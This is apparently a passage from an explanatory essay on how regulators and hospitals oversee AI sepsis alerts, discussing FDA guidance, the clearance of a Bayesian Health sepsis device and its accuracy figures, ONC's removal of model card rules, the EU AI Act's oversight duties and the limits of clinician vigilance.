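The guidance is not binding, but its examples show how FDA would treat the main kinds of hospital alert.

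| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction and drug allergy notices | Not a device, if clinicians can review the basis | They match the patient's drugs to accepted references |
| Reminders about screening or vaccination | Not a device, on the same condition | They apply practice guidelines |
| An estimate of future heart risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It gives a single answer, but there is time to consider it |
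| The same estimate for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| An alert that a patient may have sepsis or a stroke | Device | It gives a specific diagnostic output for a time-critical decision |
| An alert about deterioration based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Device | It also analyses a pattern |

The sepsis example covers any software that analyses patient information to detect the condition and alert a professional. Read literally, it includes both a neural network and a simple rule that fires when a patient meets two SIRS criteria.

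FDA bases its reasoning about urgency on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. A clinician can follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. FDA argues that both are more likely when she has no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. In its 2022 guidance, FDA had treated urgency as part of the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it to the fourth changes little in practice, and that FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Responding to a septic shock alert is clearly time-critical, but reviewing a list of ward patients during a nursing shift might not be, even if the same model produced the list.

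The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software show the relevant patient facts and any missing data. A drug alert with a link to its sources could satisfy the condition even if nobody clicked the link. Clinicians typically spend a few seconds on an interruptive alert, which is enough time to recognise a familiar warning but not to review the evidence for it.

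Regulators have some reason to worry more about over-reliance than about ignored alerts, because a doctor who follows wrong advice can cause new harm, while one who ignores a correct drug interaction warning leaves the patient in about the same position as without the software. But hospitals come to depend on alerts. At UCSF, the pharmacist was supposed to be a second check on the doctor, and the warning on his screen was part of that check.

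### A clearance, not an approval

FDA cleared the sepsis tool but did not approve it. In a 510(k) clearance letter dated April 30, 2026, FDA (2026) told Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, that its "Sepsis Flagging Device" was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Approval is a more demanding process, mostly for the highest-risk devices, in which the company must show that its product is safe and effective in its own right. Press reports have confused the two, as in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval*. The FDA documents don't use the name TREWS, but Medical Device Network describes the cleared device as one part of the TREWS platform.

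The comparison product was Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. It gives a patient one score, from up to 22 inputs, once a doctor suspects sepsis and someone has ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian Health device uses 115 inputs to monitor every adult in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and can flag the same patient repeatedly. These differences matter for false alarms, but FDA concluded that they raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

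The company tested the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first screened out patients with no sign of infection and related organ dysfunction, then physicians reviewed the remaining charts to decide who had sepsis and when it began.

| Measure | Result | Lower end of 95% confidence interval | Preset target for the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters with a flag within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% | Above 80% |
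| Non-septic encounters with no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% | Above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% | None |

The device missed its target for finding sepsis, but FDA cleared it based on what it called the totality of the device's performance. That included the share of correct flags, which FDA judged acceptable given that only about 3% of the patients had sepsis. A flag also counted as correct if it came as late as a day after sepsis began, so the 79.4% is not the share of cases that the device caught in advance. Healthcare Purchasing News repeats a claim that the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but the FDA summary contains no test of that claim. The summary also has no evidence about deaths, so the clearance does not support the reported reduction in mortality, which comes from an observational comparison.

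The label states that clinicians should not use the flag alone to decide that a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. At the rates measured in testing, a hospital with 270 encounters a day, about as many as the Michigan hospital in the study of the second Epic model, would get about 66 flags a day. About eight would be correct, and the people who receive the flags would have to identify the other 58 as false. FDA's summary describes tests of whether users understood the device, but none of whether they could tell correct flags from false ones on a working ward. The plan for monitoring the device after its launch covers the accuracy of the flags but does not mention how clinicians respond to them.

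The instruction also does not help the 48 septic encounters without a timely flag, because clinicians had no flag to weigh. Neri Cohen, a physician and executive at Bayesian Health, said in a company statement that "missing a single case is catastrophic", according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. By that standard, hospitals using the device still need attentive clinicians to find the one case in five that it does not flag in time.

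The version of TREWS in the Johns Hopkins studies did not use antibiotic orders, but the inputs to the version FDA cleared include medications, procedures and consult orders. FDA's summary doesn't name the drugs. If they include antibiotics, the device's predictions could partly reflect what doctors already suspect, as the first Epic model's did.

Bayesian Health (2026) describes its device as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive 510(k) clearance. If that is right, the Epic model had no such clearance in May 2026, although hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The model appears to fit the FDA's description of a device. Clearance would give hospitals a public summary of the model's test results, though it would not make its alerts more accurate.

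### The end of model cards for certified records

A second set of federal rules required developers to give hospitals information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and nearly every US hospital uses a certified system. In 2023, ONC adopted "model card" requirements for predictive tools in those systems. Developers had to support access to a set of facts about each tool's design and testing and maintain a process for managing its risks. According to Healthcare Dive, the requirements took effect at the start of 2025.

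ONC has now withdrawn them. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes the duties to provide facts about a tool and to manage its risks. The old duties stand until the change takes effect on December 28, 2026. ONC kept a requirement for feedback on rule-based decision support, and certified systems must still support drug interaction checks.

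ONC's reasoning included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is probably true, and it is consistent with the evidence on alerts. The clinicians interviewed about TREWS rarely had time to explore the page that explained each score. But the committee that chooses the model and sets its threshold is a more important reader of a model card than a bedside nurse. It has hours or weeks to study the card, and it can ask whether the developer trained the model on billing codes or fed it antibiotic orders. Either fact would have been a useful warning about the first Epic model.

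Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but small hospitals have little power to negotiate with large software companies. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may take on the extra work without paying any less. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

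### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

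The reference to authority goes further than FDA's guidance, because it concerns the reviewer's position in the hospital as well as the design of the software. But Article 14 also deals mainly with over-reliance. A doctor who can close an alert with one click has all the power to disregard it that the law could require, even if she never reads it. The article requires oversight to be effective, and regulators could interpret that requirement to cover a system that sends so many false alarms that nobody reads them. It is not yet known whether they will, because these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, so it would most likely apply to a sepsis model regulated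 as a medical device.

### Hospitals that test, and what they can still see

With model cards gone, more depends on hospitals testing models on their own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. In that survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health record. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done these tests, so the hospitals least able to vet a model may also most need outside information about it.

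The 61% probably overstates how many hospitals tested their models well. A hospital that scored its model on every reading from each patient's stay would have answered yes, although that method made the first Epic model look far better at Michigan than it was. Testing a model elsewhere can't replace testing it locally, because the same threshold can catch very different shares of cases at different hospitals.

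Testing also gets harder once the alerts go live, because clinicians' responses change the records. Suppose that in silent mode a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 develop sepsis, for a PPV of 20%. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and doctors treat infections early enough to prevent organ dysfunction in eight of the 20. Those eight now look like false alarms, so the PPV falls to 12% even though the alerts helped them.

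Alerts can also add recorded sepsis cases, because they prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. If ten of the other 80 flagged patients had mild organ dysfunction from another cause, those orders could turn them into recorded sepsis cases. The hospital would then count 22 correct alerts in 100 and conclude that little had changed. Retraining the model on these records would make it worse, because it would learn that patients like the eight were never at risk.

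A hospital can reduce the problem by having physicians review a sample of charts without seeing the alerts, but the physicians can't tell what would have happened to a patient who was treated early if treatment had come later. To learn that, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for a random group of patients, as the kidney-injury trial did. Doing so becomes harder to justify once staff believe the alert saves lives.

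### Whether vigilance can be the safeguard

Adler-Milstein had already questioned the reliance on clinicians in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), a JAMA opinion article with Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter. They argue that health systems are wrong to treat clinician review as a dependable defence against AI errors, because people are poor at watching for occasional mistakes in a system that is usually right. The problem grows as the software improves. A tool that is wrong once in 10 cases regularly reminds the reviewer to be careful, but with one that is wrong once in 500, she may go months without finding an error, and each check feels like wasted time. She also can't check every case thoroughly, because then the tool would save no work.

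Sepsis alerts are usually wrong, so reviewers are tempted to dismiss them all rather than trust them too much. The UCSF overdose involved both errors, since the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning and the nurse trusted the bar-code scanner over her own doubts. Telling all three to be more vigilant would have meant telling the doctor and the pharmacist to trust the computer more and the nurse to trust it less.

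One argument for keeping clinicians in charge is that they know things the software does not. In the Johns Hopkins data, their review doubled the share of sepsis warnings that were correct. The *Wall Street Journal* article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) includes a nurse's account of a sepsis alert for a patient on a cancer ward at UC Davis Medical Center in California. The nurse was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce the same abnormal white cell count as an infection. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it, and she said she risked discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

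This is one nurse's account, and there are reasons for such a rule. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed 29% of alerts for septic patients who had not yet been prescribed antibiotics, and a strict protocol might have led to earlier treatment for some of those patients. A blood test is also a small burden, but the burden grows with the number of false alarms. At a PPV of 12%, a mandatory protocol would mean about seven unnecessary work-ups for each useful one. The rule also wasted the nurse's correct judgement, which the hospital could have used to improve the alert for other patients with leukaemia.

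FDA's conditions require software to support a professional's judgement without directing it, but they apply to the developer's product. A hospital can still write a policy that turns a recommendation into an order, even when the software meets every condition. Whether a nurse can act on her own review depends on that policy and on whether she can reach a doctor at night.

The two arguments are compatible. A clinician can have the final say over a patient's care and still do a poor job of catching the software's errors. The developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the model cards support the second point without weakening the first. The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Regulators accept the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard, while Adler-Milstein and colleagues doubt that it works without more support. A figure like the 29% from Johns Hopkins could settle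 the matter for a particular alert, because it measures how often reviewers rejected a correct warning. FDA could ask for this figure in the monitoring plans of cleared devices, and a hospital could estimate it by having physicians review a random sample of dismissed alerts every few months.
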